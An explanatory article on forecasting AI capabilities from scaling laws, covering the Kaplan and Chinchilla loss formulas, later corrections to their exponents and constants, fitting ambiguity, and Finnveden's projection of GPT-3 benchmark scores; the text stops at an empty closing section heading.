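# Forecasting AI capabilities from published scaling laws, and how far AI progress can be predicted

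## What scaling laws measure and how a forecast is built on them

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its training data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). The best-known examples for language models come from two papers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as all three grow, and that the trend for compute held over a 100-million-fold range. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models to work out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data, then tested the answer by building a model called Chinchilla.

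Developers wanted these formulas for planning, since they can usually afford to train their largest model only once. Forecasters have also tried to use them to predict AI progress. If error falls along a known curve, it may be possible to estimate how capable an unbuilt model will be and roughly when somebody will build it.

*AI Forecasting Research Ideas*, by Sevilla, Ho and Heim, is a list of projects for students and interns that Sevilla and Heim posted online on 17 November 2022. All three worked at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, but wrote in a personal capacity. One project, rated medium difficulty, is to see whether Lukas Finnveden's forecasting method can be expanded and applied to more cases. In 2020, Finnveden had projected the benchmark scores of future GPT models on tasks such as arithmetic and filling in missing words. Another project, rated hard, is to re-examine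 Alyssa Vance's 2022 claim that progress on a task from one model to the next is unpredictable. If Vance is right, extending Finnveden's curves is of little use for predicting scores on any single task, however well the curves fit existing models.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth and 4.61 for one hundredth. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text, measured in nats per token.

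Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A model with a loss of 1.94 nats gives the correct token an average probability (geometric mean) of about one in seven.

Even a perfect language model would have a loss above zero, because text is inherently somewhat unpredictable (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). For example, many names could follow the words "my sister is called", and no amount of training can determine which one the writer had in mind. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the part of the loss that no model could remove the irreducible loss, and the rest the reducible loss. The irreducible loss is the entropy of the text, and the reducible loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures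 how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes this split as an exact identity. More parameters and more data reduce the divergence but not the entropy.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and N stands for how many there are. D stands for the number of tokens in training. Multiplying the two gives a good estimate of training compute:

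C ≈ 6 × N × D

The factor of six comes from counting the operations needed to process each token. The model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result once, which takes about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is therefore about 6N per token. Hoffmann and colleagues did a fuller count for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got 0.99 to 1.10 times this estimate. An error of ten per cent hardly matters in a forecast spanning several orders of magnitude.

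Chinchilla's developers trained its 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³, floating-point operations (FLOP). Some papers measure compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues use this unit in their compute law, so anyone who borrows a constant from that law has to convert it.

### Power laws and the loss formula

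A power law has the form y = k/x^a, where k and a are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k − a × log x, which is a straight line with slope −a on a graph where both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying x by a given factor therefore always cuts y by the same proportion, whatever the starting value of x.

For models trained on ample data, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.076. Doubling the parameters then multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. A forecaster can easily extend this trend past the last data point, but it can't continue indefinitely. The loss would eventually approach zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues also said that the trend must flatten at some point.

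Henighan and colleagues dealt with this by adding a constant, so that only the reducible loss, the part above the constant, follows a power law. On log-log axes, the reducible loss is a straight line, while the total loss bends as it nears its floor. They estimated the floor at 3.12 nats per token for images of eight by eight pixels. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even with data from the largest models of 2020, because the curve had not yet bent enough to show where it would level off.

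Hoffmann and colleagues did put a number on the floor for text. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. All five constants come from fitting the formula to the final losses of the training runs. The values printed in the paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though other researchers have since disputed them.

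For Chinchilla the calculation runs as follows:

- Size: (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 is about 4,868, and 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083.
- Data: (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 is about 2,517, and 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163.
- Total: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats per token.

About 0.25 nats of this is reducible, and roughly two thirds of that comes from the data term. Both terms shrink slowly. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times the parameters, and halving the data term takes about twelve times the tokens.

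The same constants give 1.993 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, against 1.937 for Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues count the two as having the same compute budget. So compute does not fix the loss until one also knows how the developer divided it. If the division is always the best one according to the formula, N and D drop out and the loss depends on compute alone. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* carries out this substitution, and putting round numbers into the resulting expression gives:

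| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Total loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.16 | 1.85 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.08 | 1.77 |

Each tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of the remaining reducible loss. Whether this is steady progress or diminishing returns depends on which column one reads, and the formula doesn't show which column is the better guide to ability. Henighan and colleagues thought reducible loss might be the better guide, because the last fraction of a nat could carry much of the meaning. They had some evidence from images. When they adapted their image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even after the image-prediction loss had come close to its floor.

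Two features of the formula are open to some doubt. The first is the value of E, the floor, which nobody observes directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) still has to extrapolate it from the losses of released models, and uses a working value of 0.593 bits per byte of text (a different unit, so not comparable with 1.69). The best model in the comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so the true floor could lie anywhere between those two values, or below 0.593. The second is adding the two penalties together. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a law in which only the larger penalty counts, so extra parameters do not help a model that is short of data. Under the sum used by Hoffmann and colleagues, extra parameters always help a little.

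### From a budget to a date

A forecast of what AI will be able to do, and when, has to get through this sequence:

future budget → training compute → loss → benchmark score → practical ability → calendar date

A scaling law relates training compute to loss. The other steps in a forecast need different evidence, and most disagreements between forecasters are about those steps.

The amount of training compute a budget buys depends on what chips cost, how fast they run in practice, and how much of the money goes into a single training run. The available data are fairly good, but indirect. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown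 about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Neither figure measures the size of a training run, because companies also use these chips to run experiments and answer users' requests. A forecaster who assumed that all of a company's spending went into one model would overestimate its training compute.

Developers often deliberately depart from the best division of compute between parameters and data, which complicates even the prediction of loss from compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained for much longer, because it costs less to run. This is a reason to use the full formula in N (parameters) and D (training tokens), which Epoch AI's *Chinchilla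 scaling* recommends as the most widely applicable of the laws in the Chinchilla paper.

The loss formulas don't predict benchmark scores. For Gopher and Chinchilla, the predicted difference in loss is about 0.06 nats. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. No one could have worked out from the loss formula that the gain would be 7.6 points rather than two or fifteen. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, equally well in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

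A single model's score on a benchmark can also vary with the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that the model scored 14.6 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, when the prompt contained only an instruction, 23.0 per cent when it included one worked example, and 29.9 per cent when it included several. The model's loss on ordinary text was the same in all three cases, so any rule for converting loss into a score has to specify the test conditions. The rule also has to be based on past scores, because there is no theory to derive it from.

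Inferring practical ability from a benchmark score is harder still, because little paid work resembles an exam question, which is short and comes with everything needed to answer it. In *Some open questions of AI forecasting*, Sevilla (2024) listed the relationship between benchmark performance and economic productivity as an unsolved question. He also asked whether existing scaling laws would still describe AI agents, systems that pursue long-term goals with little supervision, or whether agents would need their own laws.

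To get the date, the last step in the sequence, a forecaster returns to the first step, compute, and estimates when somebody will be able to pay for the required amount. Suppose an ability needs a loss of 1.85, which takes about 10²⁵ FLOP in the table above, or 17 times Chinchilla's training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Chinchilla's level, it will reach that amount in about two years; at 2.5 times a year, it will take just over three.

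Better algorithms shorten the wait. Forecasters usually account for them through effective compute, which treats doubling a method's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the compute. If efficiency also doubled every year, the two-year wait would fall to 1.4 years. Sevilla points out that this approach treats an improvement as saving the same fraction of compute at every scale, whereas some improvements, such as the Chinchilla training recipe, save a larger fraction as models grow.

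A small error in the loss an ability is thought to require leads to a large error in the compute, and so in the forecast date. Predicted loss falls by only about 0.05 nats between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so a forecaster who is wrong by that much about the required loss will be wrong about the compute by a factor of ten. If compute grows fourfold each year, that moves the date by about a year and eight months. For most tasks people care about, the uncertainty about how loss relates to ability is surely larger than 0.05 nats.

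### What a forecaster can take from a scaling-law paper

The quickest way to forecast a loss is to put N and D into the formula with its fitted constants, as in the calculation for Chinchilla. However, Kaplan and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the vocabulary and how the text is tokenized, and have no fundamental meaning, so a loss computed with one paper's constants should not be compared with a loss measured on another paper's text. The constants also reflect a limited range of experiments. The largest models in the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues had about 16 billion parameters, so even the figure for Chinchilla is an extrapolation. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and they noticed a slight curvature at high compute that their straight-line fits do not capture.

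To get from loss to benchmark scores, forecasters use tables of scores by model size, and the standard source is the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and reported results for every size on a wide range of tasks. The 6ND rule puts their training compute at between 2.3 × 10²⁰ and 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster pairs each model's score with its compute or its loss, fits a curve to the pairs and extends it to models that do not exist yet. The curve is usually an S-curve, which starts flat, rises steeply and flattens again near its maximum, because no score can go above 100 per cent. Eight points per task are too few to constrain the fit well, especially where the small models all score near chance and the steep part of the curve has barely begun. Because all eight models were trained on the same number of tokens,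 the table shows the effect of model size but not the effect of the amount of training data.

Plotted points take the most work to recover, but they can be the most valuable because they let an outsider redo the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chinchilla Scaling*, using a scatter plot from Hoffmann and colleagues, who had not tabulated their individual runs. Besiroglu's team downloaded the figure as a vector graphic and read each dot's position, which gave the model's size and training compute, and hence its number of tokens. The dot's colour gave the loss, but only to within about 0.01 nats, because the colour scale had 256 shades. Near 10²⁵ FLOP, an error of that size corresponds to a difference in compute of about 50 per cent, so a single dot is unreliable. The 240 usable dots were enough to re-estimate all five constants and calculate their standard errors.

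## The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws: how the published numbers were revised

Other researchers have since corrected the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws, the two scaling laws that forecasters use most. The correction to the Kaplan law changed how a developer should divide compute between parameters and data. The correction to the Chinchilla law changed the constants in its loss formula, which changes any forecast that uses them.

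### Kaplan's experiments and the advice to build bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens per run, so the models saw the same text several times. At a fixed number of parameters, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

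Kaplan and his colleagues looked for the model size that reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.73. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the amount of training data grew as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with 100 times the compute would therefore make the model 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. They wrote that big models "may be more important than big data".

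Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their equations could not all hold indefinitely. If data grew that slowly, models would eventually have too little text to reach the loss that the compute law predicted. They estimated that the equations would start to conflict at about 10,000 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, though they thought this could be off by a factor of ten either way. Gopher's training compute, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, was already two thirds of that estimate, which had seemed remote in 2020.

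Developers largely followed the advice. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but its developers trained it on 270 billion tokens, slightly fewer than GPT-3's 300 billion.

### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best division of compute in three ways. In the first, they trained models of several fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the bottom of each budget's U-shaped curve of loss against size. In the third, they fitted the loss formula to the final losses of all these runs.

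The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, all well below 0.73. With an exponent of 0.50, a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text.

For Gopher's compute budget, the three methods gave best sizes of 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters. Kaplan's formula gives several hundred billion, more than Gopher's 280 billion. Gopher was therefore too small under Kaplan's law and too big under Chinchilla's, and training one more model could test which was right.

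Chinchilla was that model, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a large range of tasks. This is good evidence against the 0.73 exponent, particularly since the test budget was almost 200 times the largest budget in the second method. It is much weaker evidence on whether the right exponent is 0.46 or 0.50, because a single model at a single budget can't distinguish values that close. The test also didn't check the constants in the loss formula, where the later problem appeared.

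### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap between the two laws to the learning-rate schedule. This is plausible, but later experiments suggest that the schedule accounts for little of the gap. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for nearly all their runs, so when they measured a model's loss partway through, the learning rate was still high and the loss was higher than it needed to be. This made short training runs look less effective than they were.

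Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, which was that the two teams counted parameters differently. A language model has an embedding, a table that converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues included the embedding in their parameter counts, while Kaplan and colleagues left it out because models of different depths fell on a single curve without it.

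For a large model the choice makes almost no difference, but for a small one it matters a lot. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the models in the Chinchilla paper:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N here excludes the embedding. When N is one million, the embedding adds 4.7 million parameters, so most of the model is missing from Kaplan's count. When N is one billion, it adds 47 million, or under five per cent. A series of models that grows 1,000-fold by Kaplan's count grows only about 180-fold in total. The best size therefore seems to rise faster with compute than it really does.

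To measure the effect, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models spanning Kaplan's range of sizes. They analysed the curves as Kaplan's team would have, leaving out the embedding parameters. This gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the revised ones, even though the formula behind the curves has an exponent of about 0.5. They also trained five very small models, and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

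Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took the experimental route. They reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then changed the set-up step by step, over more than 900 training runs. On RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text, the results were:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter across the budgets tested |
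|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer settings, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates, an omission of roughly 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest.

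Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero. In Kaplan's experiments it lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For small models on small compute budgets, the best stopping point would have come before the warm-up ended or soon after. These models had to get through the warm-up to learn properly, so they appeared to need more text than they really did. Larger models were not affected in this way, so the need for data appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it really did.

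The batch size, the number of tokens processed in each step, caused a similar problem. At half a million tokens per step, the best small runs lasted only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few.

Pearce and Song differ slightly from Porian and colleagues on how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song account for nearly all of the difference between 0.50 and 0.73 with counting and small scale alone. Porian and colleagues point out that Kaplan's raw fit gave 0.88, which his team reduced to 0.73 to allow for the oversized batches, so there was a larger gap to explain. The experiments by Porian's team deserve more weight because they used about as much compute as Kaplan's, roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's. Still, counting is the largest single step in their table too. Both teams also find that the learning-rate decay matters little. Porian's team tuned their settings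 on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured their result, but they checked for this and thought the effect was small.

All of these errors shrink as models grow, so they bend the curve at the small end and make its slope misleading for extrapolation. A forecaster could not have detected this from how well the line fit the data. In Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's set-up, the straight line explained 99.9 per cent of the variation on RefinedWeb, slightly more than the line fitted after all the corrections, which had the right slope.

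The same faults affected Kaplan's law for loss. In that law, total loss falls as compute increases, with an exponent of 0.057. The Chinchilla formula gives an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178 for reducible loss, which is the part above a fixed floor. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's equation, which has no floor, to their artificial curves, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. An equation without a floor can fit small models well because their losses are still far above the floor.

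### The refit of the Chinchilla formula

The Chinchilla paper's results were inconsistent, which suggested an error. Chinchilla used 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with the first two methods, but the constants from the third method, the formula that forecasters use, imply that about 70 would have been best.

Besiroglu and colleagues looked into this with the 245 training runs they had recovered from the published scatter plot. The recovery was imperfect because the colour scale was limited and the axis for model size had no tick marks, so they assumed that each label was centred on its value. For the main fit, they dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70 per cent higher than those of other runs with similar compute, leaving 240. Including the five outliers raises the estimate of B, the constant that scales the data penalty, from about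 2,100 to 12,500, with a standard error of 61,650. The best ratio changes much less, to about 26 tokens per parameter.

A second sign was how narrow the published confidence interval was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an 80 per cent interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent from their third method. Besiroglu's team found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times wider. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the published one would require 2,500 times as many training runs as Besiroglu's team analysed, or about 600,000. Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

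One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The program adjusts the formula's five constants until the total error across all the runs stops shrinking. Hoffmann's team had averaged the error over the runs instead of adding it up, which made the values small enough to trigger the early stop. The confidence interval came from bootstrapping, which repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data to see how much the answer varies. Those fits also stopped early, close to where they had started, so they all gave nearly the same answer.

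The Chinchilla paper also rounds the data exponent β to 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. For a typical run of 100 billion tokens, the rounded value makes the data penalty about 13 per cent too large. This rounding causes most of the visible misfit between the printed formula and the recovered data, but stopping the fit early caused larger errors in the constants themselves.

Putting Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens into each version of the formula gives:

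| | Printed constants | Unrounded originals | Besiroglu's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Chinchilla's size penalty | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla's data penalty | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.247 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
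| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

B is five times larger in the refit, but the higher exponent β more than offsets this at Chinchilla's scale, so the data penalty falls by half and is about equal to the size penalty. Because extra data helps less under the refit, a developer should spend more of the budget on parameters, and the best ratio drops from 70 tokens per parameter to about 20.

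### How the correction changes a forecast

Chinchilla's predicted total loss rises by less than two per cent in the refit, from 1.94 to 1.97, so the correction makes little difference to a forecaster who needs only that number. The reducible part falls by 36 per cent because the estimated floor is higher. The floor is still uncertain, with a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss under the refit.

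Comparisons between models change even more. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.057 nats below Gopher's with the printed constants and 0.026 nats below with the revised ones. Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, so the revision roughly doubles the MMLU gain per unit of loss estimated from this pair.

Revising the constants can raise or lower the forecast of the compute needed for a given ability. In the earlier example, an ability needs a total loss of 1.85. With the printed constants, reaching that loss takes about 10²⁵ FLOP. With the revised formula, it takes about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 400 times as much, because 1.85 is only 0.03 above the lowest loss the formula allows. If training compute grows fourfold a year, this moves the forecast date back by more than four years.

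Suppose instead that the ability requires half the reducible loss of today's best model. The revised exponents are higher, so reducible loss shrinks faster with compute, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute instead of about 90. This makes the forecast date about five months earlier. A forecaster therefore has to know which kind of loss a threshold refers to and which set of constants it came from. A threshold of 1.85 calculated with the old constants has no clear meaning in the new formula.

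One later check supports the revised constants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that all 50 model sizes in the Chinchilla paper differ from the sizes that a standard parameter-counting formula gives for the listed architectures, by 7.4 per cent on average and 15.2 per cent at most. They repeated the fit with three versions of the sizes, and neither the constants nor the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter changed much.

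They then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor left the exponents almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters, up to about 40 million, moved the size exponent α between 0.20 and 0.48 and the floor between 1.57 and 1.90. The effect is this large because a fixed number of parameters is a much larger share of a small model than of a big one. Leaving out the embedding parameters distorted the Kaplan team's results in much the same way.

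### Reproducing and reusing a published fit

Few papers give readers enough information to find mistakes like these. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed over 50 papers on scaling trends. Of these, 45 described the trend with a power law, and most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. The equation, training set-up and fitting method vary between papers, and each can change the conclusions, including the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and her co-authors propose a checklist for researchers publishing scaling studies.

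Even with full reporting, the constants would remain uncertain, because very different values can fit the same data about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu's team recovered. They ran the usual fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points, much as Hoffmann's team had done. Then they searched for other constants that fitted at least as well as the ones it returned, and compared their predictions at up to 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Depending on the dataset, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. With compute growing fourfold a year, the predicted dates for reaching that loss would differ by roughly two to three and a half years.

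Some of this spread comes from poor fitting, since the usual procedure left errors between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. Better fitting would narrow the spread but might not remove it. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that differed 75-fold in compute, although both had errors within one per cent of the minimum.

Their remedy is a search that divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any fit inside each box could have. It discards a box if that error is larger than the error of a fit already found, and splits the remaining boxes until it has found the minimum. A similar search gives the highest and lowest predictions among all the fits whose error is close to that minimum. The resulting range shows how much a forecast depends on the choice among these fits. It isn't a confidence interval, because it attaches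 no probabilities to them.

For someone who wants to reuse a published law, these papers suggest some practical checks:

- Find out what the parameter and compute figures include. Pearce and Song recommend total parameters and total compute, and an equation for loss that has a floor.
- Look for the unrounded constants. Besiroglu and colleagues warn that even exponents with several significant figures may not be precise enough, because the model sizes and token counts they apply to are so large.
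- Compare the ratio of tokens to parameters that the formula implies with the ratio the same researchers chose for their own large model. In the Chinchilla paper, this comparison would have exposed the problem.
- Refit the law if the data are available, and report the range of forecasts from all the fits that do about equally well, as Mlodozeniec and Frei advise.

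## Projecting GPT-3's benchmark scores to larger models

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) used the benchmark tables in the GPT-3 paper to estimate how much training compute a model of the same kind would need to get nearly everything right. He wrote before the Chinchilla paper, so his compute figures use Kaplan's law, which underestimates how much data large models need. He later checked his curves against three newer models.

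### Turning eight models into curves

The GPT-3 paper reports scores for eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Finnveden sorted the few-shot results, where the prompt includes some worked examples, into the paper's 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Raw scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, because random guessing earns 25 per cent on a four-option test and nothing on a translation. Finnveden therefore rescaled each one:

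normalized score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

If the maximum on a four-option test is 95 per cent, a model that scores 60 has a normalized score of (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 0.5. The maximum is partly guesswork. Where the paper gave a human score, Finnveden set the maximum about 5 per cent above it, and for translation he somewhat arbitrarily chose 55 per cent. These guesses matter most when a model scores close to the maximum. A model that scores 90 on the four-option test has a normalized score of 0.93 if the maximum is 95, and 0.97 if it is 92.

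He also averaged over categories instead of individual benchmarks. Arithmetic has ten benchmarks, while the average category has about 4.5, so the sudden rise in arithmetic scores at the largest model size made OpenAI's average appear to accelerate. The acceleration is much weaker when each category counts equally. The drawback is that a single set of SAT analogies then counts as much as SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight language tests.

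Finnveden plotted the scores against loss rather than model size, because OpenAI had trained each of the eight models on 300 billion tokens. This was far more text than a sensible developer would have used for the small models, so they did better than models of their size normally would. The largest model got barely enough. A line fitted to scores and sizes would therefore be too flat, and would underestimate what a bigger model could do with a suitable amount of data.

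Using loss avoids this problem, but only if loss is a good proxy for downstream performance. Finnveden called this his crucial assumption. It would fail if a small model trained on a lot of text were systematically better or worse at the benchmarks than a large model trained on little text, even though both predicted text equally well. The GPT-3 data can't show whether this happens, because no two of the models had the same loss. Finnveden was happy to make the assumption, and hoped that deviations on individual benchmarks would average out.

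On a graph of normalized score against the logarithm of loss, most categories rose at similar rates and looked fairly straight. He fitted two kinds of curve to them. One was a straight line, which he expected to be too optimistic above 90 per cent. The other was an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Here x is the negative logarithm of the loss, x₀ is the point where the model gets halfway from chance to the maximum, and k sets the steepness. Near the maximum, the remaining error shrinks as a power of the loss. He preferred the S-curve as a median guess but thought it more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it, because the scores had not started to level off.

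The choice matters a great deal for the last few percentage points. On an S-curve of this kind, going from 90 to 99 per cent takes slightly more orders of magnitude of compute than going from 50 to 90. Finnveden wrote of "near-optimal" performance without fixing a score, so his forecast is somewhat imprecise. A reader of the later graphs objected to the S-curve itself and recommended a formula that joins several power laws. Eight noisy data points are probably too few to fit that formula, but the objection is fair, because how fast models improve from chance may be weak evidence of how fast they approach the maximum.

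### Arithmetic, scrambled words and adversarial questions

Three categories did not fit the straight lines. On arithmetic and word scrambling, which asks the model to put shuffled letters back in order, scores stayed flat across the small models and rose very quickly across the large ones. The third was ANLI, short for Adversarial Natural Language Inference, which asks whether a hypothesis is consistent with a description. People wrote its questions over three rounds, each time trying to fool a model trained on the questions from the earlier rounds. The full-sized GPT-3 had only just started to do better than chance on it.

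Finnveden left arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI out of the straight-line projections, and left ANLI out of the S-curves as well. He saw arithmetic and scrambling as narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick, and concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce big surprises across a wide range of tasks. One commenter instead attributed the difficulty to how text is split into tokens. GPT-3 reads numbers and words in irregular chunks, so it first has to learn how the chunks are spelled. The commenter predicted that much smaller models would match GPT-3 if they read single digits or letters. Under either explanation, a forecaster with only the small models' scores would have missed the rise.

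### From loss to compute

To find out what a given loss would cost, Finnveden used Kaplan's law for model size and data:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

It gives the loss of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens until it stops improving. The constants are N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³, D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³, α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. For each loss, he looked for the N and D that reach it with the least compute, using 6ND as the compute for a single pass through the data. At the minimum, D grows as N^(0.076/0.103), or N^0.74, so compute grows as N^1.74.

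Finnveden could also have used Kaplan's simpler law relating loss to compute, but he did not trust it beyond about a trillion parameters. Past that point it conflicts with the law for model size and data, as Kaplan's team had noted. His best explanation was that larger models learn more from each pass over a text and so need fewer passes, but this trend has to end when they need only one.

At a price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, his estimate for 2020, the formula gives:

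| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at 2020 prices | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | $1.3 million | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.66 |
| 2.4 × 10²⁶ | $1 billion | 7.8 × 10¹² | 5.1 × 10¹² | 1.24 |
| 2.4 × 10²⁸ | $100 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹³ | 1.02 |
| 2.4 × 10²⁹ | $1 trillion | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 0.92 |

The first row is close to GPT-3's real size and data, but its loss is lower than GPT-3's actual loss. GPT-3 used about six times as much compute as the formula predicts for the loss it reached. Finnveden thought this was because a model of that size still needs several passes through its data, and he expected the gap to close as models grew. A second set of constants in the same paper by Kaplan and colleagues makes his compute estimates two to five times larger. He treated that difference as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

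The formula sets no minimum for the loss. Finnveden nevertheless expected benchmark scores to keep improving with compute even after the loss curve flattened, because he thought only the reducible parts of the loss and the benchmark error mattered.

### The conclusions and their price

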